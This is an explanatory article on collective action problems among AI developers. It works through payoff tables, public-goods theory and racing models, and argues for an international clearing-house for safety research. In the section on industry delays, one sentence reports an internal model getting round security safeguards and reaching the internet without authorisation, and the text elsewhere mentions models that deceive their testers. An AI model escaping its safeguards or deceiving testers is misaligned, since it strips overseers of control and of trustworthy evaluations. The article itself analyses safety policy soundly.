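# Collective action problems in AI development and the case for an international clearing-house for AI research

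## What a collective action problem is, and what a clearing-house does

In a collective action problem, each party acts in its own interest, and together they produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached by cooperating. Overfishing and air pollution are examples. Since the 2010s, researchers have applied the idea to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Each company gains by moving fast, while much of the benefit of its safety work goes to rivals and the public, so the companies may do less safety work overall than they would all like. One possible remedy is an international clearing-house, a central body that would collect research findings from competing developers, check them and pass them on under agreed rules.

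### Two developers and a release date

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a finished model that they could release today or hold back for three months of further safety testing. The customers are worth 10 units of profit in total. If both companies release at the same time, early or late, each gets 5. If one releases first, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Every model released without this testing also has an expected cost of 2 to each company, because it may cause an accident that brings lawsuits, lost trust and hasty regulation on the whole industry.

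| | B delays | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A releases early** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The numbers are only illustrative. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) presents the same kind of table with letters instead of numbers.

Company A does not know what B will do, so it has to consider both cases. If B delays, A gets 5 by delaying too and 8 − 2 = 6 by releasing early. If B releases early, A gets 2 − 2 = 0 by delaying and 5 − 4 = 1 by releasing early. Early release is better for A by 1 in both cases. B faces the same payoffs, so both release early and each gets 1, though each would have got 5 if both had delayed.

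Early release is a dominant strategy here, meaning that it is the best option for a company whatever the other does. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The table has one equilibrium, in which both companies release early. A company that switched to delay by itself would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual delay is not an equilibrium, since either company could move from 5 to 6 by releasing early. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other.

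The dilemma arises because neither company has a reason to count the losses its early release causes its rival. Releasing early gains a company 3 in sales and adds 2 to its risk, while its rival loses 3 in sales and also takes on 2 in risk. More generally, if a company gains *g* in sales by releasing early and each untested release does harm *h* to each company, early release is dominant when *g* > *h*, and both companies end up worse off whenever *h* > 0. So the dilemma exists only when 0 < *h* < *g*. If a company expected to lose more than 3 from its own accident, it would test first whatever its rival did.

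The table leaves out the public. Suppose each untested release also does an expected 4 units of harm to people outside the two companies (economists call this a negative externality). The total value for everyone is then 10 if both companies delay and 2 − 8 = −6 if both release early. Underinvestment in safety means spending less money, time or talent on safety than would be best for everyone affected, counted together. Some of it comes from the companies' rivalry, which they would be glad to escape. The rest comes from harm that falls on outsiders, and a pact among developers gives them no new reason to care about that harm.

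### How well the table fits

The Axios news article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described a growing view in the industry that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. According to Fudan University's summary of its position, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has similarly argued that a laboratory that paused by itself would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

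Since then, two companies have each delayed training on their own. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had put off pre-training its next model, the first main stage of building it, until at least January. Lotz (2026) reported both delays in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* and noted that both companies had acknowledged the competitive disadvantage. Under the payoffs above, neither company should have delayed. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so the assumed penalty for waiting needs checking case by case. Still, a delay of some weeks is only a small test of those payoffs,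 because it may cost little in sales and an incident like OpenAI's raises a company's own estimate of *h*.

Askell and colleagues also qualify this assumption. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, which sometimes outweighs the value of being first. They present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage. Drug companies care a great deal about speed, yet they do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that this is because regulation, liability and customers have made the companies bear more of the cost of their failures, which raises *h* in the notation above.

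Whether trust matters depends on the game's payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B delaying. A should delay if 5*p* + 0(1 − *p*) is greater than 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 0 > 1. This is false for every value of *p*, so in the original table A gains nothing from learning B's plans. Now suppose customers punish a company that rushes out a model while its rival is still testing, and its payoff falls from 6 to 4. The condition becomes 5*p* > 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > ½, so a company should delay if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to delay. This game, a stag hunt, has two equilibria, in which both companies test or both rush, and credible information about the other side can determine which one they reach.

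Askell and colleagues also count the stag hunt as a collective action problem if each company believes its rival will defect. They add that real companies interact repeatedly, which gives each a reason to build a reputation and to fear retaliation, so a single-round payoff table probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. But companies may disagree about whether a given amount of testing honours an agreement, which makes cheating harder to detect and punish.

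Cooperation between competitors can harm other people. A price war is a collective action problem for sellers, but it benefits buyers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from solving the problem by agreeing to keep prices high.

### Free-riding on other people's safety work

Safety work includes both holding back a release and finding out how to make models safe, but the incentives for the two differ. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Free Rider Problem*, Garrett Cullity makes a more general distinction between contributing to a shared good through restraint, such as limiting pollution, and contributing by giving up resources for it.

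Suppose a method for catching a model that deceives its testers costs 3 to develop and, once published, is worth 2 to each of two companies. Together they would gain 4 for a cost of 3, but a company that paid alone would lose 1, so each waits for the other and the method is never developed. With ten companies the total benefit would be 20, but still none would gain by paying the full cost alone. Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit without paying towards it. It especially threatens public goods, which nobody can be kept from using and which one person's use does not diminish. A published safety method is close to a public good. If its inventors share it only with paying members, it becomes a club good, meaning that outsiders can be excluded but use still does not diminish it.

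Small groups can solve collective action problems more easily. Cullity points out that when contributors are few and the good is important, contributing can serve a person's own interest, as when someone joins a local patrol because there is no police force. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If the method above were worth 4 to one of them, that company would develop it unprompted, but it might not tell anyone.

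Some failures to work together are coordination problems, in which the parties' interests match and they lack only information about each other's choice. Two laboratories, for example, may both want a common format for reporting accidents but not have agreed on one. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) makes the divide between converging and diverging interests its primary distinction. A central office can settle a reporting format fairly easily, but it would have a much harder time persuading a company to give a rival something valuable.

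### From bank cheques to research findings

The word "clearing-house" comes from banking. About 1775, a few London bankers hired a room where their clerks could meet to exchange the notes and bills each bank held against the others and settle up. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this a century later in a chapter now online as Econlib's *The Clearing-House System*. Some of the principal bankers thought the arrangement questionable and stayed away, and the members kept the newer joint-stock banks out until 1854.

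The saving comes from cancelling debts against each other. Suppose bank X owes Y £100, Y owes Z £90 and Z owes X £80. Paying these debts separately takes £270 in cash. If the banks settle through one centre, X pays in £20, Y and Z draw out £10 each, and all three debts are settled. *The history of interbank settlement arrangements* (Norman, Shaw and Speight, 2011) dates daily settlement in London from 1775, but the banks settled in pairs until 1841. Even pairwise settlement saved a lot of cash. In 1839 the clerks cleared about £3 million a day with £200,000 in banknotes and £20 in coin.

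A clearing-house also cuts the number of relationships. The 26 London banks of Jevons's day formed 325 pairs, but with a clearing-house each bank needed to deal with only one counterpart. This feature carried over when people began to use the word for information. Merriam-Webster's *clearinghouse* gives the banking sense first, then defines the word as a central agency for collecting, classifying and distributing information. InforMEA's *Clearing-house Mechanism*, a glossary entry on environmental treaties, gives the example of the international convention on biodiversity, which set up a clearing-house so that all governments could get the information and technologies they needed.

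The analogy has a weakness that matters for AI. Bankers brought cheques to the clearing-house to collect money that other banks owed them. A developer that brings a safety finding is owed nothing, so there are no mutual debts to cancel. It has paid for the research, and its rivals get the benefit. Unless the rules tie what a member receives to what it contributes, its best course may be to attend, listen and say little. A clearing-house for research can therefore run into the free-riding it is meant to relieve.

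A clearing-house also differs from other bodies that might stand between rival developers. A regulator can order a company to act and penalise it for refusing, while a clearing-house has power only over the exchange and can, for instance, cut off a member that stops contributing. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing-house for software vulnerabilities (White House, 2026). According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it mainly coordinates repairs and does not direct companies to make them. A joint laboratory, such as the particle-physics centre CERN, employs researchers to produce new results, while a clearing-house handles results produced by others. A scientific assessment panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, reviews existing research for governments, while a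 clearing-house passes companies' unpublished findings to engineers who could soon use them.

Standards bodies write down what good practice requires. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Such standards could require every developer to run a test without giving any of them a better one. Existing organisations do mix these roles. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Askell and colleagues cite as a success in self-regulation, both inspects plants and spreads good practice among them.

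A clearing-house for safety research could affect what A and B choose only by changing their payoffs or what they know about each other, because it would not set release dates. It might change the payoffs by making testing quicker. If shared methods cut the three months to a few weeks, releasing first would win fewer customers. With *g* down from 3 to 1.5 and *h* still at 2, testing before release becomes the dominant strategy. But a finding that makes models safer can also help a rival build more capable ones, and a developer that expects this has another reason to keep the finding private.

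### Who is racing, and across which borders

Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time. In December 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also lists Meta among the world's leading laboratories. All four are American or American-owned, but they compete with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This is an AI race, a competition in which developers gain from reaching a capability before their rivals, and no single government can set rules for all the competitors. Companies can also move, and Askell and colleagues warn that strict rules in one country may lead countries to compete for developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of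 AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Sharing findings requires less of governments than a pause does, but a national clearing-house would still leave out some competitors.

Do AI developers do less safety work than they would all prefer? If so, is competition the reason, rather than ignorance of the risks or indifference to harm to others? And if competition is the reason, would an international clearing-house change what they do?

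## De Neufville and Baum's primer on collective action in AI

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* in the journal *Technology in Society* in August 2021. Many researchers had already written about competition between AI developers, but de Neufville and Baum thought that most of this work drew too little on the much older social science of collective action. Their article explains collective action theory to readers from several fields, uses it to classify the AI literature, and reviews the solutions.

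De Neufville and Baum define collective action broadly, as the actions of two or more agents that combine to achieve a result. This includes collective action problems, but also cases in which people reach a good result simply by following their own interests. They see a need for collective action in AI to agree on rules and standards, to develop AI that benefits people broadly and not just its developers, and to avoid competition or conflict that makes AI unsafe.

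A conceptual review can help readers work out what kind of problem two developers face, given their interests, but it cannot show how far the interests of real companies diverge, how much safety work competition has displaced, or whether a remedy works. It also depends on the literature it covers. De Neufville and Baum found that writing on collective action in AI concentrates on avoiding catastrophe from advanced systems, so researchers may have neglected more ordinary problems.

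### Converging and diverging interests

The two companies in the release-date example had diverging interests. In coordination problems interests converge, and the primer gives common AI platforms as an example. Suppose laboratories A and B must each choose a software format for safety tests, and each can run the other's tests only if the formats match. A has built its tools around format 1 and B around format 2.

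| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | A gets 4, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |
| **A uses format 2** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 4 |

If both use format 1, B would prefer that both used format 2. But if B switched alone, its payoff would drop from 3 to 1, so it stays with format 1. A is in the same position when both use format 2. Either format is therefore an equilibrium, and once the laboratories have settled on one, nobody has to enforce it.

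The laboratories may still fail to agree on a format. If they have to choose without talking, there is a third equilibrium in which each picks at random, with a 60% chance of picking its own favourite. Their formats then match only 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and each laboratory has an expected payoff of 2.2, less than the 3 it would get if both used the other's favourite. A clearing-house could solve this just by announcing a format, because each laboratory would want to follow if it expected the other to.

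De Neufville and Baum conclude that collective action is generally easier when interests converge. In many real cases, including this one, they converge only in part. Both laboratories want a common format, but each wants its own to be chosen, and they could argue for a long time about which to adopt.

### Four kinds of good

How hard it is to cooperate also depends on the kind of good people are trying to provide. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of good, each shown here with an AI example.

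| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an hour on a cluster of AI chips | Club good: a safety test that its inventors share only with paying members |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good: a public set of test questions | Public good: a published method for catching deceptive models |

The test questions are rivalrous because developers can use them up. A developer that trains its model on the questions gets a higher score, but the test becomes a worse measure of what the model can do. Each developer gains a little this way, but together they ruin a test that was useful to all of them, much as fishing boats deplete a shared fishery. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) classifies computing power, research funding and specialised staff as both rivalrous and excludable, which makes them private goods. Safety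 research therefore uses up private goods to produce knowledge that any number of people can use.

An item's place in the table can change. Kouper, Jolley and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Action and Public Participation in AI*, point out that AI can be a club, private or public good depending on context. A model that customers reach through a paid service is roughly a club good, until so many people use it that they have to queue. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model), it can no longer stop anyone from copying them. Publishing weights is hard to reverse, as is publishing a safety finding.

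According to de Neufville's summary of the primer, individual and group interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable and non-rivalrous. The provider can limit its use to people who have given something in return, and the supply does not run out.

### Total, best and weakest effort

The primer also separates outcomes that depend on a single actor from outcomes that depend on some combination of actors. Economists have exact rules for how individual contributions determine an outcome. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that earlier work had assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person provides. The amount is instead the smallest individual contribution under a weakest-link rule and the largest under a best-shot rule.

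Suppose three developers put 1, 3 and 8 units of effort into safety, and one of them then adds 2 more.

| What counts | Result at first | Lowest contributor adds 2 | Highest contributor adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Best effort | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Weakest effort | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The rule that applies determines where the extra money should go. If the best effort counts, it should go to the strongest laboratory, but if the weakest counts, giving it to that laboratory would be a waste. Blomquist and colleagues give an AI example for each rule. Developing common standards for assessing safety takes the combined effort of many parties, as did regulating the aerosol chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A breakthrough in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified, needs to happen only once. Unsafe development in any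 one place could endanger everyone, as an outbreak of disease can.

The rules also produce different incentives. Suppose each unit of the result is worth *b* to each of the three developers, and each unit of effort costs *c*. Under the total-effort rule, one more unit of effort from one developer is worth 3*b* to the group but only *b* to that developer. If *b* < *c* < 3*b*, no developer makes the extra effort, even though the group would gain more than the effort costs.

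The best-shot rule has the same gap. Also, even if *b* > *c*, so that one developer would gain by doing the work alone, each would rather somebody else did it. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 3, a developer that provides one unit ends up with 1, while the other two get 4 each without contributing.

Under the weakest-link rule, all three developers must each add a unit to raise the result by one. This costs them 3*c* in total and gains them 3*b*, so it is worth doing only if *b* > *c*. In that case, each developer also gains by matching the others. Each may still hold back because it expects the others to, which makes this a coordination problem.

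Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in experiments where people chose in sequence. As predicted, people free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. They offer this as one explanation of why people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts.

The result applies only partly to AI, because developers disagree about the rule and the payoffs, both of which an experimenter can fix. The encouraging result for weakest links also assumes that every developer values safety enough to match the others. If one developer considers the risk negligible, its *b* is below *c*, so it will stay at 1 and the other two cannot improve the outcome however much they spend.

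It may be enough for one laboratory to discover a safety method, but if a single accident could harm the whole industry, every laboratory has to apply it. A clearing-house could pass findings from the strongest laboratory to the weakest, but it is less certain that the weakest could use them. Blomquist and colleagues observe that the expertise needed to apply safety knowledge remains concentrated in a few institutions and regions.

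### When a race is dangerous

AI races are a major focus of the literature that de Neufville and Baum reviewed. They divide these races into near-term and long-term ones. Near-term races include competition between companies and between armed forces, and the literature they found on them deals mainly with military uses. Long-term races are races to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) or superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human abilities).

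*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* treats some AI races as dangerous, those in which a developer's interest in moving quickly diverges from the general interest in safe and beneficial AI. Racing might also bring useful AI sooner.

For example, suppose that competition brings forward a medical AI system by six months, and that each month is worth 3 units to the public, or 18 in all. Competition also raises the probability of a serious accident from 1% to 3%. If the accident would do 500 units of harm, the expected harm rises by 10 and the public gains 8 from the race. If it would do 5,000 units of harm, the expected harm rises by 100 and the public loses 82. The developers take the same safety shortcuts in both cases, and they might well race in both if most of the harm would fall on other people.

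The example also suggests why researchers worry most about races to advanced AI, where the loss could be very large. De Neufville and Baum add that the two types of race may be connected, since near-term races could affect the long-term development of AI. The two types look less distinct now than in 2021, because the companies that compete for customers are also trying to build artificial general intelligence.

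A large enough danger may align interests again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. In terms of the release-date example, a country would hold back if it expected to lose more from its own system than it could gain by being first. This depends on what governments believe about the danger, so shared evidence about risks could matter as much as shared methods for reducing them.

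### Regulation, markets and self-organisation

De Neufville and Baum find three main types of solution in the literature: government regulation, private markets and community self-organising. They think all three can help with AI but that none is likely to solve every problem.

Governments can use regulation to bind companies that would never join a voluntary scheme. In the release-date example, where early release was better by 1 unit, a fine of 2 units for releasing an untested model would have made delay the dominant strategy for both companies.

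The fine works only where the government has the power and the will to impose it. Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, blames the failure of international AI governance so far on a political economy that makes coordination close to impossible. The United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and Chatham House advises states and companies to prepare now for the coordination that may become possible after a crisis. A government may also be slow to fine its own leading AI company if it sees that company as a national asset. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, draws on international political economy theory, which holds that states often have reason to rely on powerful corporations rather than constrain them.

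*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes market mechanisms that price, measure and mitigate the risks of AI, including private firms that compete to sell assurance services. An insurer, for example, can charge a careless developer more, which gives the developer a reason to take care before anything goes wrong. But the premium reflects only losses the insurer would have to pay for, so it leaves out any harm for which the law does not make the developer liable.

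Markets also underfund basic research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. Public grants therefore remain essential. The article also suggests an unusual remedy, requiring developers to buy insurance from a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or from a joint association of insurers. This would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research.

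The method in the earlier example costs 3 to develop and is worth 2 to each of two companies. If the benefit consists of fewer accidents and a mutual insurer covers both companies, the insurer can spend 3 to develop the method and save 4 in claims. It also has a reason to share the method with both companies, as a clearing-house would.

Some proposals combine the state and the market. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) would have governments set the goals, license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. Hadfield also co-wrote the 2019 paper with Askell and Brundage, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They want to use industry's technical skill without letting industry decide which values AI should serve. The scheme depends on how well governments license the regulators, because a company that can choose its regulator may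 look for a lenient one.

In community self-organising, the people who use or produce something make and enforce their own rules. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities do this with shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, finds that theorists have given this approach much less attention in AI than markets and the state, even though it is spreading through data trusts and cooperatives. Reis argues for collective action by AI workers. People inside the field know the technology and can change their rules quickly, but they cannot compel outsiders, and they may write rules that benefit themselves and harm the public.

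A clearing-house that developers set up and run would be a form of self-organising. It could also draw on the other two types if governments required members to report certain findings or insurers charged members less. De Neufville and Baum favour a mix of this general kind, with different solutions for different problems and scales. They add that governance should take account of how transparent developers are about their technology. Transparency matters to all three types because regulators, insurers and fellow members can only respond to conduct they can observe.

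*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of research on AI safety and AI ethics, sorted papers by how they engage with the other field. In each group, about 14% to 16% of papers discussed how racing makes safety a collective action problem. These papers largely agreed that competition undermines precautions, but disagreed mainly about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable. Their agreement reflects a shared view among researchers and does not measure how much competition has reduced safety work.

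### Safety findings as a club good

A safety finding can be a club good, and de Neufville and Baum expect interests to be easiest to align for goods of this kind. Suppose that ten companies form a club to develop the same method, worth 2 to each, and divide its cost of 3. Each pays 0.3 and gains 1.7, and a company that refuses to pay goes without, so paying is in every company's own interest. A clearing-house could create the same incentive by admitting only companies that contribute money or findings of their own.

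One of several difficulties is that secrets get out. Blomquist and colleagues expect that companies can use intellectual property to restrict safety knowledge for a time, but that the knowledge ultimately influences practice across the field. If so, membership is worth paying for mainly because members learn things sooner.

Findings are also hard to sell, because a company cannot judge what a finding is worth before reading it and has no need to pay afterwards. A clearing-house could help by having its own experts check each finding and vouch for it to members who have not yet seen it.

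A developer may also lose something by sharing a finding, even though sharing does not use it up. Suppose the method reduces its inventor's accident costs by 2 units and brings in 3 units of extra sales for as long as its rivals lack it. The inventor would lose those 3 units by sharing. The nine other members would each gain 2 units from safer models, so they could each pay the inventor a third of a unit and still keep most of their gain. But they would have to agree on how much the inventor had lost, and the inventor has an incentive to exaggerate.

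The most serious difficulty arises when the weakest effort determines the result for everyone. In the example of the three developers with efforts of 1, 3 and 8, the two stronger ones might form a club and share everything. The middle developer might then reach 8, but the weakest would stay at 1, and so would the result for everyone. The club funds its findings by excluding non-members, which also keeps those findings from the developer whose accident the others have most reason to fear.

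Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure, which would protect sensitive technical details while letting key safety methods spread widely. A clearing-house could, for example, share findings with outsiders later or in less detail than with members. The more it shares with outsiders, though, the less reason they have to join and contribute.

### AI safety as a global public good

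Blomquist and colleagues refine the primer's classification by separating safety from the tools that produce it. Everyone benefits from a low risk of AI catastrophe, and no country can shut another out of that benefit. The tools, however, can be excludable or rivalrous. For example, a company can pay for a testing system and keep it private, even though the system protects many people who aren't customers. So even if AI safety is a public good, a particular finding may not be one, and its owner may not share it.

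International statements have also used "global public good" to mean quite different things. Blomquist and colleagues compare four documents from 2024. A group of leading Chinese and Western scientists applied the term to safety measures and verification, while the Manhattan Declaration, signed by 21 researchers and policy experts, applied it to scientific understanding of AI. A Chinese report emphasised the ability to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body included several of these along with infrastructure for poorer countries. A clearing-house for technical findings would serve only some of these aims.

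The paper's main contribution to the discussion of a clearing-house is what Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox", in which safety measures often require advanced capabilities and may also help to produce them. Blomquist and colleagues list safety work that developers can separate fairly cleanly from capabilities, such as procedures for responding to accidents, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content. Other safety work is closely tied to capabilities, including research on making systems more reliable and on supervising them at tasks people find hard to check.

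The line is hard to draw even in De Neufville and Baum's own paper. They warn that advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could enable riskier applications, but later list interpretability tools among the work that developers can credibly separate. They put evaluation frameworks in either group, depending on how much AI reasoning the frameworks require. A clearing-house would probably have to judge findings one by one, because knowing a result's research field isn't enough to judge the risk of sharing it.

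Blomquist and colleagues also warn that framing safety as a public good could make it seem like everyone's responsibility, so that the few companies and states building the most advanced systems feel less responsible for it. Companies may also invest less in safety research if others expect them to give away results they paid for. A clearing-house with compulsory sharing could therefore spread existing findings but reduce the number of new ones.

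Joint funding would avoid that problem. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international Safety Project, which would be a joint laboratory rather than a clearing-house. It would bring researchers together and give them exceptional computing power and access to models. Safety is a public good that may be underfunded by default, so the project would pool contributions.

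Some countries might provide safety without any agreement. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, whose members have the resources and incentive to provide a public good whatever others do. A great power might develop safety standards for its own reasons and benefit everyone, but acting alone might also provoke its rivals to race harder. Blomquist and colleagues advise matching the solution to the problem, because it wastes time to seek an international agreement when single companies can do the work, or to press single companies when the work needs several countries. They leave open whether calling something a global public good has ever led people to cooperate more.

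*In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an article in *Global Public Policy and Governance* from Georgia Tech's school of public policy, classifies the problem differently. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, it treats global AI governance as a common good. Influence over the world's rules is non-excludable because the United States, China and the European Union can all try to shape them, but rivalrous because if one of them dominates, the others cannot.

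The comparison with a fishery is strained because fishing fleets that limit their catch can all have fish next year, whereas three powers cannot all be dominant, even if each settles for a little less. Ostrom's lessons seem to fit better where the parties share something they can all preserve, such as confidence that nobody will misuse what others disclose.

The article's practical advice does not depend on the comparison. It recommends a polycentric arrangement, in which several governing bodies operate independently but interact, rather than a single central authority. It also draws on Ostrom's principles for making rules last, including clear boundaries, agreed monitoring, accessible ways to settle disputes, and penalties that start small and grow with repeated violations. Under this model, several regional or national clearing-houses might exchange findings with one another. A member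 that contributed nothing might first lose early access to new findings, and be expelled only if it kept using others' findings without contributing its own.

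## Formal models of why racing developers spend too little on safety

In most industries, customers, courts and regulators make companies pay for at least some of the harm their products do. Askell and colleagues argue that all three pressures are weaker in AI, so companies may spend too little on safety even before competition makes matters worse.

### Why customers, courts and regulators may not be enough

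Customers can punish a careless company only if they can tell that it is careless. Buyers of a large AI model have trouble judging its safety, much like airline passengers, who cannot inspect aviation software. They could wait to see which models cause accidents, but this works poorly if a single accident could be irreversible. The developer may not know how safe its model is either. Nobody can test every possible input, and it is hard to explain why a neural network produces a particular output, so an overconfident company may underinvest in safety in good faith.

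Courts have trouble holding AI companies liable because much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. When a justice system buys software to assess defendants before trial, for example, the software's biases mainly hurt the defendants. Other harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, have too many causes for a court to blame one company. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. If a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $1,000 billion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $0.1 billion.

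Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology to set good rules, and without it they may be too strict or too lenient.

Competition weakens the incentives that remain. A sensible company will spend on safety until another dollar would bring a better return elsewhere. In a race, a dollar spent on speed also improves the company's chance of finishing ahead, so the company shifts some money from safety to speed. Its rivals then expect to finish lower, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety work. Askell and colleagues think this could continue until winning is barely worth anything to the winner.

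Askell and colleagues model companies as caring only about profit, and consider this a worst case. Many people who work in AI care about how their systems affect others, which usually pushes towards more safety. Askell and colleagues also warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling if people in the industry come to believe it of each other.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Let *a* be a company's payoff if both companies test, *b* if it tests alone, *c* if it rushes alone and *d* if both rush. If it thinks its rival will test with probability *p*, it should test when

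*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Askell and colleagues draw five factors from this condition, one for each of its terms. The table shows how they apply to the stag-hunt version of the release-date example, where *a* = 5, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. With these values, a company should test if *p* is above ½.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example | *p* must now exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
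| High trust | Each expects the other to cooperate | *p* rises | ½ |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | *a* rises from 5 to 6 | ⅓ |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | *b* rises from 0 to 0.5 | ⅓ |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone is worth less | *c* falls from 4 to 3 | ⅓ |
| Shared downside | Mutual rushing is worse | *d* falls from 1 to 0.5 | ⅓ |

In the original prisoner's dilemma, where *c* was 6, trust cannot help unless *a* comes to exceed *c*.

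The factors also affect each other. If A learns that a new liability law has made rushing less attractive to B, A has more reason to trust B, and B may then trust A more. Distrust can spread in the same way. Close competition makes cooperation harder because a company that cheats is more likely to take the lead. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did.

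The five factors show which changes help, but they don't predict how careful a racing developer will be. Predicting that requires a model in which developers choose a level of safety.

### How a close rival lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. A team's capability is how quickly it could build the AI without precautions. Its safety level, *s*, is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first, and only its AI affects the outcome.

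A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the top team leads the second by Δ. If the top team chooses safety level *s*, the second team has two options.

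- It can stay behind. The top team's AI works with probability *s*, so the second team expects (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can overtake. Because it has Δ less capability, it must set its own safety level below *s* − Δ. It does best by going only just below, which gives it almost *s* − Δ.

The second team gains by overtaking only if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The top team's payoff from winning is *s*, so it chooses the highest level of safety at which the second team has no reason to overtake. That level is *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if the top team's lead is at least *e*.

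With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the top team's safety level is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 40%. At that safety level, the second team expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it stays behind and just under 0.3 if it overtakes. If the top team chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team would expect 0.4 from staying behind and almost 0.5 from overtaking, so it would overtake, and the probability of disaster would be slightly above 50%.

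*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model with the same payoffs and gives the same rule for the winner's safety. That rule describes the safest equilibrium. In less safe equilibria, the second team cuts its safety further than it would want to if it won. This does not lower its payoff as long as it loses, but it forces the top team to take more risk to stay ahead.

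Both papers also average the risk over teams whose capabilities are drawn at random. The table uses their formula for a case in which capability and safety both range from 0 to 1 and matter equally to speed.

| Average probability of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. With *n* teams, the average gap between them is 1/(*n* + 1), which is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

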